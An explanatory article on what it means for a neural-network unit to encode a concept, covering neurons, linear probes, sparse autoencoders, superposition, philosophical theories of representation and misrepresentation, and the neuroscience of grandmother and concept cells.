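# What It Means for a Unit in a Neural Network to Encode a Concept: Single Neurons, Linear Probes and Sparse Features Learned Without Labels

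## Neurons, directions and learned features

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines how each layer sorts its inputs, by adjusting the strengths of the network's connections until the outputs come out right. When a trained network classifies dogs correctly, researchers may therefore ask where inside it the difference between dogs and everything else shows up, and they often answer that some part of the network "represents" or "encodes" the concept. They may base this claim on any of three kinds of evidence. A single neuron may respond to dogs and little else. A simple classifier may be able to predict from the activity of a whole layer whether the input contains a dog. A second network, trained without labels to break the layer's activity into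 recurring parts, may find a part that tracks dogs.

Neuroscientists faced a version of this choice first. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) link early work on artificial neurons to the "grandmother cell" theory, which holds that the visual system has specific cells for specific objects or people. They describe a later shift in both fields from studying single neurons to studying whole populations.

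### Activation vectors and directions

For a given input, each neuron in a layer has an activity, which is a single number. These numbers, listed in order, are the layer's activation vector for that input. If the layer has two neurons, the vector is a pair of numbers that can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis per neuron. If it has 4,000 neurons, the vector is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, which can't be drawn but follows the same arithmetic.

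A direction is a fixed weighting of the neurons. Multiplying each neuron's activity by its weight and adding the products reduces the activation vector to a single number. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the vector (2, 1) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the special case in which that neuron has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0. A "dog neuron" and a "dog direction" can therefore be compared, because each yields one number per input, and one can examine how that number relates to the presence of dogs in the input.

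Researchers use the word "feature" both for a component inside the model and for a property of the input, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Using separate words avoids this ambiguity. A concept is a property that an input has or lacks, such as containing a dog. A unit is whatever inside the network might carry the concept: a neuron, a direction, or one of the learned features described below. A concept need not have a name. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered limiting "features" to properties that people understand, but were reluctant to because a network that predicts how proteins fold might pick up a chemical structure that people do not at first understand.

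### Localist, distributed and sparse codes

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the main kinds of code with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscience literature. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen kinds of object. A localist code, in which each neuron stands for one thing and can be interpreted alone, could use sixteen neurons, one for red circles, one for red squares and so on. At the other extreme, a distributed code could use four neurons that are each on or off, because they have sixteen joint settings, one for each kind of object. In this code, many neurons represent each object, each neuron helps represent many objects, and an observer can learn very little from one neuron alone.

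A code with eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes, lies between these. A red circle activates two of them. Whether the code is localist depends on which items one considers. It is localist for colours and shapes, since each has its own neuron, but not for objects, since every object needs two neurons and every neuron is used for four objects.

A code is sparse if only a few of its many elements are active for any one input, whatever those elements stand for. The sixteen-neuron code is maximally sparse because only one neuron is active at a time. A code can also be both sparse and distributed, if it represents each thing with its own small set of neurons out of thousands.

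The sixteen-neuron code is also the first case here where the kinds of evidence conflict. It has no neuron for red, but the summed activity of the four neurons for red objects is 1 when the object is red and 0 otherwise, so a linear classifier would detect red perfectly. Olah concludes that the code still has no "red" feature. The sum does define a direction for red, but a similar sum detects "black circle or white triangle" just as well, and the code does not represent red any more directly than that arbitrary pair.

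### Three claims about dogs

| | "This neuron is selective for dogs" | "Dogs can be decoded linearly from this layer" | "An unsupervised dictionary contains a dog feature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the concept | A researcher, often after looking at the inputs that excite the neuron most | A researcher, in advance, by labelling examples | A researcher, after training, by naming a feature or matching it to labels |
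| What the researcher fits | Nothing | One weight per neuron and an offset, to predict the labels | A set of directions, to rebuild activation vectors from a few of them at a time |
| What the researcher measures | How far the neuron responds to dogs and to nothing else | Accuracy on labelled examples kept out of the fitting | How closely the feature's activity follows the presence of dogs |

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fits the selectivity claim. It responds to dog heads whichever way they face. They checked it against photographs and synthetic images optimised to excite the neuron. Another neuron in the same network is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A researcher who tested it only on pictures of animals would have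 called it a cat neuron.

The classifier in the decodability claim is a linear probe. It computes a score *w·h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector, *w* a direction and *b* an offset, and it predicts "dog" when the score is above zero. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that its predictions agree with the labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe to study a network layer by layer, and found that linear probes separated the classes better at deeper layers.

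A dictionary is a learned set of directions whose sparse combinations approximate the activation vectors, and each element is a feature. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn one. In the notation of *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a standard SAE computes feature activities *z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and then rebuilds the activation vector *h* as *Dz* + *c*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors, plus a penalty on *z* that keeps most activities at zero. The researcher chooses the number of features, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading that number as a count of what the network contains.

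This procedure doesn't use categories such as "dog". Researchers compare the features with human categories afterwards. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on each of the 40 layers of the image model DINOv2 and compared the features with the category tree of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In that tree, Pembroke corgi falls under corgi, and corgi under dog. At layer 36, they found 90 features that each responded to several categories, and to exactly those under one broader heading, such as whales or warships.

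Few matches are so neat, and the result depends on the rule for matching. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) count a feature as "on" whenever its activity is above zero, and look for the feature with the best F1 score on each labelled concept. The F1 score is high only if the feature is on for most instances of the concept and for little else. Groups of up to three features consistently matched better than single ones. Dictionaries with random weights also produced matches, which improved as the dictionaries grew because there were more candidates. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract that baseline. On photographs of birds with labelled attributes, every type of SAE still scored well below linear probes fitted to the same activation vectors.

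So all three procedures use labels at some point. Labels determine the probe's direction, but they are only used to score neurons and learned features, which already exist by then. None of these scores is enough to show that a unit encodes dogs, because philosophers, as Williams and colleagues explain, also require that carrying information about dogs be the unit's function.

### Two neurons, three concepts

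A network small enough to draw makes the differences easier to see. It has a layer of two neurons and has to carry three concepts: dog, car and tree. Each concept has its own direction, of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- dog: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

An input's activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. There are eight possible states. Activities can be negative here, and 0.87 is half the square root of three, rounded. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement as a worked example and note that small networks have learned it in training without being designed to.

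| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dog and tree | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Car and tree | −1 | 0 |
| Dog, car and tree | 0 | 0 |

"None" and "all three" both give (0, 0), so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart using this layer. The other six combinations each give a distinct state.

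Reading the concepts back means taking the activation vector's component along each of the three directions and replacing negative values with zero. When only a dog is present, the components are 1 for dog and −0.5 for each of the others. The −0.5 is interference, which arises because the directions are not at right angles. It is negative here, so replacing it with zero makes the reading exact. With a dog and a car, the components are 0.5 for each of those and −1 for the third concept, so the reading gives the right two concepts at half strength. With all three present, every component is zero.

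In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, along directions that are not all at right angles. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third concept has to overlap with at least one of the others. Whether the overlap does harm depends on how often the concepts occur together. If dog, car and tree each appear independently in one picture in ten, all three appear together in about one picture in a thousand, and exactly two appear in about 27 in a thousand. If each appears in half of all pictures, one in eight contains all three and three in eight contain exactly two.

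Shi and colleagues analyze this trade-off in an even smaller case, where two concepts share one neuron. One concept raises the neuron's activity by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. When both are present, they cancel and the network misses both. If each concept occurs independently with probability *p*, the expected number of errors per input is 2*p*². Using the neuron for one concept and ignoring the other gives *p* expected errors. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors when *p* is below one half, and a fifth as many at *p* = 0.1.

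Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress five numbers of unequal importance into two and then reconstruct all five. When the five were rarely zero, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear version of the network never kept more than two, because it lacked the nonlinear step at the output that can filter out small interference.

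Two neurons are an unfavourable case. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large layer can hold many more concepts than it has neurons, with little interference between any two. Olah and colleagues report an apparent example in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron for cars, and the next layer spreads that signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. This finding covers only one group of connections and does not establish that the layer as a whole carries more concepts than it has neurons.

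The toy example also assumes that each concept adds one fixed direction and that these contributions sum. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and it may not hold everywhere. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures, though they add that this interpretation is contested.

### Privileged bases, ablation and steering

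A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts are each encoded by their own neuron, and the two directions are then rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other.

Whether it makes sense to treat the neurons as special therefore depends on the architecture. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The toy applies no such function to its two neurons, so dog lies along neuron 1 only because of how the coordinates were chosen. The distinction has practical effects in real networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that accounts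 for how it matches verbs to subjects. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the activities right after the nonlinear function as when they used the output of the same block, where a further set of weights has mixed those activities. They suspect that the privileged basis is the reason.

We can experiment on both the toy and the trained networks, as well as observe them. Ablation means removing a unit's contribution to see how the network's behavior changes. Colin and colleagues set the unit's activity to zero, while Arora and colleagues mostly set it to its average over a dataset, since zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Steering means adding to a unit's activity, or setting it to a chosen value, to see how the output changes. Arora and colleagues changed the model's answers about state capitals by steering small groups of neurons that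 link a city to its state. When concepts share dimensions, the effect of steering also depends on which other concepts are present. Adding the dog direction to the toy's empty state produces exactly the state for a dog, but adding it to the state for a car and a tree produces (0, 0), so the reading shows no dog, car or tree.

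## What it takes to encode a concept

Much of the evidence for a dog neuron or a dog feature is a correlation. The unit is active when the input contains a dog and mostly silent when it doesn't. The shortest route from that evidence to a claim about representation is this:

1. Unit U covaries with concept C.
2. Whatever covaries with C carries information about C.
3. So U represents C.

The first premise is empirical, and it is easier to satisfy than it looks. A large network has so many units that, for almost any property, a few will track it by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and target properties grows with model size. Testing the unit on new inputs rules out many of these correlations.

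The second premise is close to a definition. The mutual information between a layer and a concept is the amount by which learning the layer's activity reduces uncertainty about the concept, or *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *h*), where *H* measures uncertainty in bits and *h* is the activation vector. For example, if dog, car and tree each appear independently in half of all pictures, there is initially one bit of uncertainty about whether a picture contains a dog. In the two-neuron network that carries these three concepts, the activation vector determines whether a dog is present for six of the eight combinations. The other two, "none" and "all three", share the vector (0, 0), so a dog is equally likely to be present or absent. These two combinations make up a quarter of all pictures, so a quarter of a bit of uncertainty remains on average, and the layer carries 0.75 bits about dogs.

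Philosophers mostly reject the step from carrying information about something to representing it. One objection is that carrying information is too common to be enough for representation. A person's heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a definition based on information alone makes causes and effects represent each other. It also gives each state too many contents. A simple cell in the visual cortex responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, so it carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture.

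The information a state carries does not by itself explain how the state can misrepresent something. Baker and colleagues imagine two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image. That person reaches to the left for an object on the right, so it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the internal states of both people carry the same amount of information. Similarly, if smoke means fire in the sense of reliably indicating it, then there is fire wherever there is smoke, and smoke cannot be wrong about fire. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan describes a robust notion of representation that allows for misrepresentation, in contrast to "merely representing".

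Someone who is happy to say that heart rate represents excitement can accept that information is easy to find, and many machine learning researchers do use "represent" that loosely. The point about error is harder to dismiss, because people often use representations to explain why a system got something wrong.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds these worries into a test for neural networks. She cuts the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, the encoder, turns an input into an activation vector. The part after it, the decoder, turns that vector into an output. The network performs a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. Running all the inputs through the encoder produces a set of activation vectors. She suggests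 that this set represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The criteria apply to the whole set of vectors because a single vector doesn't vary, so it has no mutual information with anything. It is informative only relative to a way of decoding the set it belongs to. Harding counts the information criterion as met when a researcher can train a probe that predicts the property well on inputs not used in training.

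Under the use criterion, removing the information about a property from the vectors, and nothing else, should make the output worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a language model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Without information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might also be worse, but that would not be evidence that it had been using information about singular and plural. Harding designs interventions on activation vectors to test whether a model uses information in this way.

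In Harding's invented example of misrepresentation, BERT, a language model adapted to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room," and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. For this suggestion to explain the mistake, some state in the network must stand for the word's part of speech, it must be wrong in this case, and correcting it must make the model more inclined to accept the sentence. A network with no information about parts of speech would not be misrepresenting the word. For Harding, the state is wrong because the decoder, using it in the usual way, processes the input as if it had a label that it doesn't have, so the standard of error comes from the task.

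The two-neuron network meets all three criteria if its task is to list the concepts present. It has the 0.75 bits, and the final reading step uses them because it has no other input. When a dog, a car and a tree appear together, the vector is (0, 0) and the reading shows no dog. This is a miss rather than a false alarm, but Harding's definition still covers it because "no dog" is also a label. Removing the reading step would leave the two neurons and their information unchanged, but nothing would use that information.

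Harding presents the criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation will combine differently, and she warns philosophers against treating them as necessary and sufficient conditions. She thinks people who study language models could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. The criteria also do little to settle which of two closely correlated properties a state represents. If no intervention can change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, she allows that the content may be genuinely indeterminate.

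### Usable and used

Baker and colleagues consider similar elements separately. In their example, a rat is looking for food in a maze, and a state in its brain may carry information about the texture of the walls. That information is useless for finding the way through but useful for climbing out, so usefulness depends on the goal. The state may or may not hold the information in a format that later stages could readily decode. Even if the information is both useful and decodable, the rat's brain may never use it. Baker and colleagues sort these four aspects (information, usefulness, usable format and actual use) into three levels at which researchers work.

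| Level | What makes a state a representation | What the level is good for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on some property, and not by accident | Studying how a layer compresses or separates data, without arguing over the word | What counts as an error, and which of many correlated properties is the content |
| 2. Usable | It holds information relevant to a goal, in a format that a plausible decoder could read | Explaining how a system could perform a task, and what its earlier stages achieve | Whether the system uses the information, and which goal or decoder to assume |
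| 3. Used | It makes a difference to later processing or behaviour | Explaining how the system does perform the task, and which state led to a given mistake | Often the format and exact content, and the role of states that matter only for future learning |

A linear probe is a standard Level 2 tool, while ablation and steering belong to Level 3. Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are not a ranking. An engineer who wants to reuse a trained network for a new purpose needs the right information in a usable format, and has no reason to care whether the original network used it. Harding wants to explain why a network succeeds or fails at a task, and information alone is not enough for that.

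On this view, some disputes about whether a layer "represents" a property are only apparent, because the two sides are working at different levels. But a reader can't always tell which level an author has in mind. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some marked a higher level for their thinking than for their publications, and nobody marked the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that a reader can learn what "represents" means in a paper more reliably from the paper's method than from its vocabulary.

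### Retinas and heartbeats

The retina's output contains all the information that vision provides about which objects are in view, and that information is plainly useful. But a linear classifier could recover the objects only after many further stages of processing. The retina's output therefore fails Level 2 if a usable format means one that a linear decoder can read, but passes if the decoder is the rest of the visual system, which does recover the objects. Baker and colleagues give the analogy of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key.

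Harding's criteria may not exclude the retina either. The retina meets the information criterion if the probe is powerful enough, and the brain certainly relies on retinal signals to recognise objects. The same is true of the pixels that enter an image classifier. If anything keeps pixels from representing dogs, it is a restriction on which decoders are allowed. Harding suggests some restrictions, including linearity, but treats them as open to revision. With such a restriction, we can also say what a network's layers achieve. They cannot add information about the input, but they can increase how much of it a simple decoder can use.

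The opposite problem arises when a signal carries information that the system doesn't use. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. A doctor can easily learn about the pumping by listening to the noise with a stethoscope, but the noise is a by-product that the body doesn't use to circulate blood. Similarly, a unit in a network could track dogs closely while nothing downstream depends on it, and a probe would find it just as easily as a unit that mattered.

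The doctor does use the thump, and Baker and colleagues accept users of this kind. For them, the user is whatever the state feeds into during a task, which may be a later brain area, the whole animal or an outside observer. The content can change with the user. Neuroscientists, for example, use the level of oxygen in the blood as a sign of neural activity, whatever the neurons themselves represent. A researcher with a linear probe is like the doctor with the stethoscope. The probe's success shows that the researcher can use the layer's activity to detect dogs, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it that way.

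### The disjunction problem

Correlation alone gives no grounds for saying that a neuron or brain state has misrepresented something. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI researcher, uses two cases to show why. Neuroscientists have reported cells in the human brain that respond to pictures of the actress Halle Berry. If one of these cells also fires at an impersonator, it correlates with Halle Berry and her impersonators together, so on that evidence it means "Halle Berry or an impersonator" and its response is correct. In the second case, someone looks out of the window at night and takes a cow for a horse, which activates the brain state that usually goes with horses. On the same kind of evidence, that state means "horse, or cow at night", so it is also correct when there is a cow outside.

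This difficulty is known in philosophy as the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains it using a crude causal theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. In the example, a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat. Since something other than a cat has now caused the state, its content can't be "cat". It must be something like "cat or small fox", which makes Joan's belief true. Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way, so the theory can't account for false beliefs of this kind.

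The natural repair, counting only the causes that operate in good conditions such as decent light and a clear view, does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives several reasons. Even in perfect light, a dog causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so it is still unclear why the content is "dog" and not "retinal image of a dog". Asking someone what kind of animal is called Fido may also trigger the state under normal conditions. And one could say that the state means "dog in good light", or that it means "dog" in good light and something else after dark.

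The problem affects research on artificial networks. InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars seems to encode the whole disjunction, since nobody supposes that the network keeps mistaking cars for cats. When a horse neuron sometimes fires at cows in the dark, the network seems to have made a mistake. Yet a list of the inputs that excite the neuron has the same form in both cases. The AI researcher in the dialogue points out that a network's true horse representation could therefore look polysemantic just because the network is sometimes wrong. The F1 score that Klotz and colleagues used to match features to concepts has the same ambiguity, because it penalises a feature for being active on inputs that lack the label. Such activity may mean that the researcher has the wrong concept, or that the concept is right and the network made a mistake.

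### Function and prediction

One family of answers, called teleosemantics, uses function to explain how a representation can be wrong. Ruth Millikan and others hold that the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped ancestral animals survive, which explains why there are still hearts. The thumping sound doesn't explain this, so it isn't a function. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, but fails to perform it. The philosopher Fred Dretske applied the idea to information. On his definition, a state indicates a horse only if a horse is there, so it can't indicate one falsely. But a state can have the *function* of indicating horses, and fail at it by occurring when the animal is a cow.

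Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that an advantage of teleosemantic theories is that they explain error. He also notes that they are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its history. In Donald Davidson's Swampman example, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy behaves just as he does but has no evolutionary past, so on the classical version of the theory its states represent nothing.

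It is also unclear whether history is precise enough to determine what a detector represents. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, many of which are flies. Evolution may have favoured a fly detector or, on the rival hypothesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a detector of black dots, which fed the frog because flies look like black dots. A reader who commented on the dialogue raises a similar doubt about the cow. If none of the observer's ancestors saw a cow at night, selection never acted against mistaking one for a horse, so it is hard to see where a standard that excludes cows would come from.

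Landau and Keren explain that, on Nicholas Shea's theory, functions can come from learning, design and feedback that stabilises successful behaviour, as well as from evolution. Swampman's states would represent nothing at first, but would acquire content as he learned from his successes and failures. This theory suits neural networks, which have a training history but no biological ancestors. Harding remarks that their tasks are easier to specify than an animal's, because training optimises an explicit objective.

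Even so, the errors that researchers want to find may not be errors under the training objective. If a language model trained to predict text writes that the earth is flat, and the passage would have continued that way, the model has done what it was trained to do. Harding adds that modern models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that people then give them tasks for which nobody explicitly trained them. Another commenter on the dialogue doubts that training gives individual units functions at all. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, if it had enough of them, suitably arranged. The network as a whole could still have a function, but this is a serious objection to saying what a single neuron or feature is for.

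A rival answer, from another commenter, is that activating a horse neuron at the sight of the cow is a mistake if and only if it causes bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer thinks brown fur and black and white patches equally likely, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the flashlight shows a cow, the observer was wrong, and we can tell without knowing anything about ancestors. The answer also covers distinctions that never mattered to survival, such as the one between stars and comets. Success semantics is a related philosophical theory on which the content of a belief is fixed by the conditions under which actions based on it succeed. Nanay (2013) argues that the theory's existing form faces decisive objections, but tries to save its core for some very simple mental states.

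The weak point of the prediction account is that predictions have contents too. If the observer expects a horse, we still have to explain why the expectation is of a horse and not of a horse-or-cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the recurring danger for causal theories as assuming the meaning they set out to explain, and reports no agreed solution. For some artificial networks, the regress does stop. The example in the dialogue is a network that removes noise from images and turns a murky cow into a horse. Its output consists of pixels, which a researcher can compare with the clean photograph without first deciding what anything means. The function account leads to the same verdict here, since the network was trained to remove noise. The two accounts would lead to different verdicts about a network whose weights came together by accident. Applying the function account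 also requires knowing what training favoured, whereas the prediction account requires only the finished network.

### Representation talk as a modelling aid

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks that much of this effort goes into the wrong question. Richmond asks what scientists gain by describing a state as a representation, rather than what property makes it one, and answers that they gain a source of models. Engineers treat voltages in a circuit as standing for "true" and "false" so that they can use the structure of logic to understand the wiring. Historians use the motion of the moon to model one part of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Similarly, when scientists say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face as a model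 of what the brain does.

On this view, "misrepresentation" marks a case where the brain departs from the model. Scientists may set such a case aside as noise or study it for what it reveals about the mechanism, as they do when people see faces in electrical outlets. The response to a perfect fake face matters for what it reveals about the processes under study, and whether the face counts as misrepresented is no longer a deep question.

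The models still have to be accurate. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates both with where the mouse is and with which way it intends to turn. But the second correlation exists only because mice tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn, so location makes the better model. Richmond claims that we can understand why these explanations work without defining representation, but doesn't deny that there is such a property. This is persuasive when researchers agree on which ability they want to explain. When they don't, as with a language model that serves many purposes, which states count as errors will depend on the ability they choose. Richmond accepts this and replies that ordinary scientific standards, such as how well a model fits with other models, can settle the choice. The real disagreement is with Millikan and Shea, who want the content to be a fact about the system regardless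 of what anyone hopes to explain.

### Carrier and content

The discussion so far has involved both which part or aspect of the network does the representing and what it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle, or carrier, and the second the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* argues that the word "feature" is ambiguous because it merges the two, and that they need separate research. For an image classifier, a question about content is whether it represents dogs or merely fluffy things, and a question about the carrier is whether it does so with a neuron or with some other direction.

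Answering one of these questions may not answer the other. Rotating the axes of the two-neuron network, along with its reading step, changes the carrier for dog but not what the network detects. A researcher may also know which neuron fires at the impersonator without knowing whether it stands for Halle Berry or for anyone who looks like her. With a linear probe, researchers choose a content and look for its carrier, whereas a dictionary gives them carriers whose contents they don't yet know.

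Activation vectors and concepts need not match one to one. Harding observes that the same vectors can carry information about several properties, such as whether a noun is singular and the sentence's grammatical structure, so an intervention aimed at one may disturb the other. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against looking for a single kind of carrier. A language model may store some content in its weights and some in its activation vectors. Directions can carry content, as can distances between vectors, but distances do so only if the network has an operation that uses them. Williams and colleagues note that a state might stand for an object, a property or a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Finding units that match single concepts would not by itself show how a network combines them into facts.

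### Concepts without names

A unit may encode a concept that people can't specify and therefore can't test for. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, examines a technique called network dissection, which compares the image regions that excite a neuron with regions that a program has labelled from a fixed list of concepts. The technique's developers reported a neuron for airplanes in a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. But the best match on the list may be wrong if the right concept isn't on it. Räz suggests that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars rather than to a plane. Users could supply their own example pictures instead of relying on a fixed list, but the result would still be ambiguous because any finite set of pictures fits more than one concept.

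A concept does not need a name. If it did, a unit that tracked the unfamiliar chemical structure imagined by Elhage and colleagues would start to encode a concept when a chemist named the structure, even though the network had not changed. Harding expects some properties to be "alien", meaning they do not at first reduce to existing concepts, and wants researchers to control for them too. Räz also allows that a network may represent something people can't grasp but does not call it a concept, a difference that is largely about how to use the word.

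A researcher who admits unnamed concepts can no longer dismiss "horse, or cow at night" merely because nobody has a word for it, since it is also a property that an input can have or lack. The researcher has to reject it on other grounds, whether the unit's function, the predictions the concept leads to or what a good model requires. Better test images can narrow the choice, but they can rule out only the alternatives that someone has thought of. Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic data, which for the airplane neuron could mean pictures of shiny tubes that are not planes and of planes that look nothing like shiny tubes.

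## Grandmother cells and concept cells in the brain

The term "grandmother cell", the popular name for a neuron that might stand for one concept, comes from a joke. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told MIT students about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon who treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the brain cells that encode his mother. As Barwich recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), the patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own. Encouraged by this result, the surgeon turns to grandmother cells.

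Two years earlier, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, and had suggested that each stage of vision combines the outputs of the stage before. Because people perceive faces and objects rather than lines and edges, Konorski expected the highest stages to contain cells for faces and objects. He called these cells gnostic units, from the Greek word for knowledge.

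William James speculated in 1890 that consciousness is attached to a single "pontifical" cell. Charles Sherrington rejected that idea in 1940 in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. Horace Barlow took a middle position in his 1972 "neuron doctrine" for perception. He thought that a few cells, which he likened to a college of cardinals, represent each thing a person perceives, which would now count as a sparse code.

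Konorski and Barlow expected several cells for each concept, and Lettvin's surgeon has to remove several thousand to erase the concept of one mother. The one-cell version is a caricature that is easy to refute, and defenders of grandmother cells reject it too. If each concept had only one cell, the death of that cell could erase a person's concept of their grandmother, and a researcher who recorded from a thousand cells out of a billion would have one chance in a million of finding it.

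### Four claims in one

Calling something a grandmother cell combines at least four claims:

- Selectivity: the cell responds to few of the things that researchers have tested.
- Invariance: it responds to the same thing in different forms, such as several photographs, a drawing and a written name.
- Exclusivity: it codes for nothing else, including things that nobody has tested.
- Readability: an observer can tell from this cell alone whether the thing is present.

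A cell that fires at one photograph of a grandmother and at no other picture is selective but not invariant. A cell can also be exclusive but hard to read. If it fires only at grandmother, but only one in ten of the times she appears, an observer can infer almost nothing from its silence about whether she is there. A cell that fires reliably at both grandmother and the Eiffel Tower isn't exclusive, but an observer who knows that the patient is looking at family photographs can still tell from its firing whether she is in them.

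### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The most famous evidence comes from people with epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can record individual cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe in eight such patients. This region deep in the brain includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

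In a morning session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. A few hours later, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small clusters of cells that they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. For 51 of the 132, the strength of the response distinguished pictures of one person or thing from all the others.

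One cell in a patient's left hippocampus fired in response to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, averaging nearly five spikes shortly after each picture appeared. It was almost silent for most of the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, images of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other images of Catwoman.

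These cells are highly selective, and their invariance goes well beyond shared visual details. The 51 signals that passed the test are just 5 per cent of the signals the researchers recorded. Only eight responded both to a person or object and to its written name, although the researchers tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions.

The evidence that each cell responded to only one concept was weaker. Eight of the 51 cells responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. When the researchers tested the Aniston cell again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. A cell in another patient responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that any of their cells coded for only one thing.

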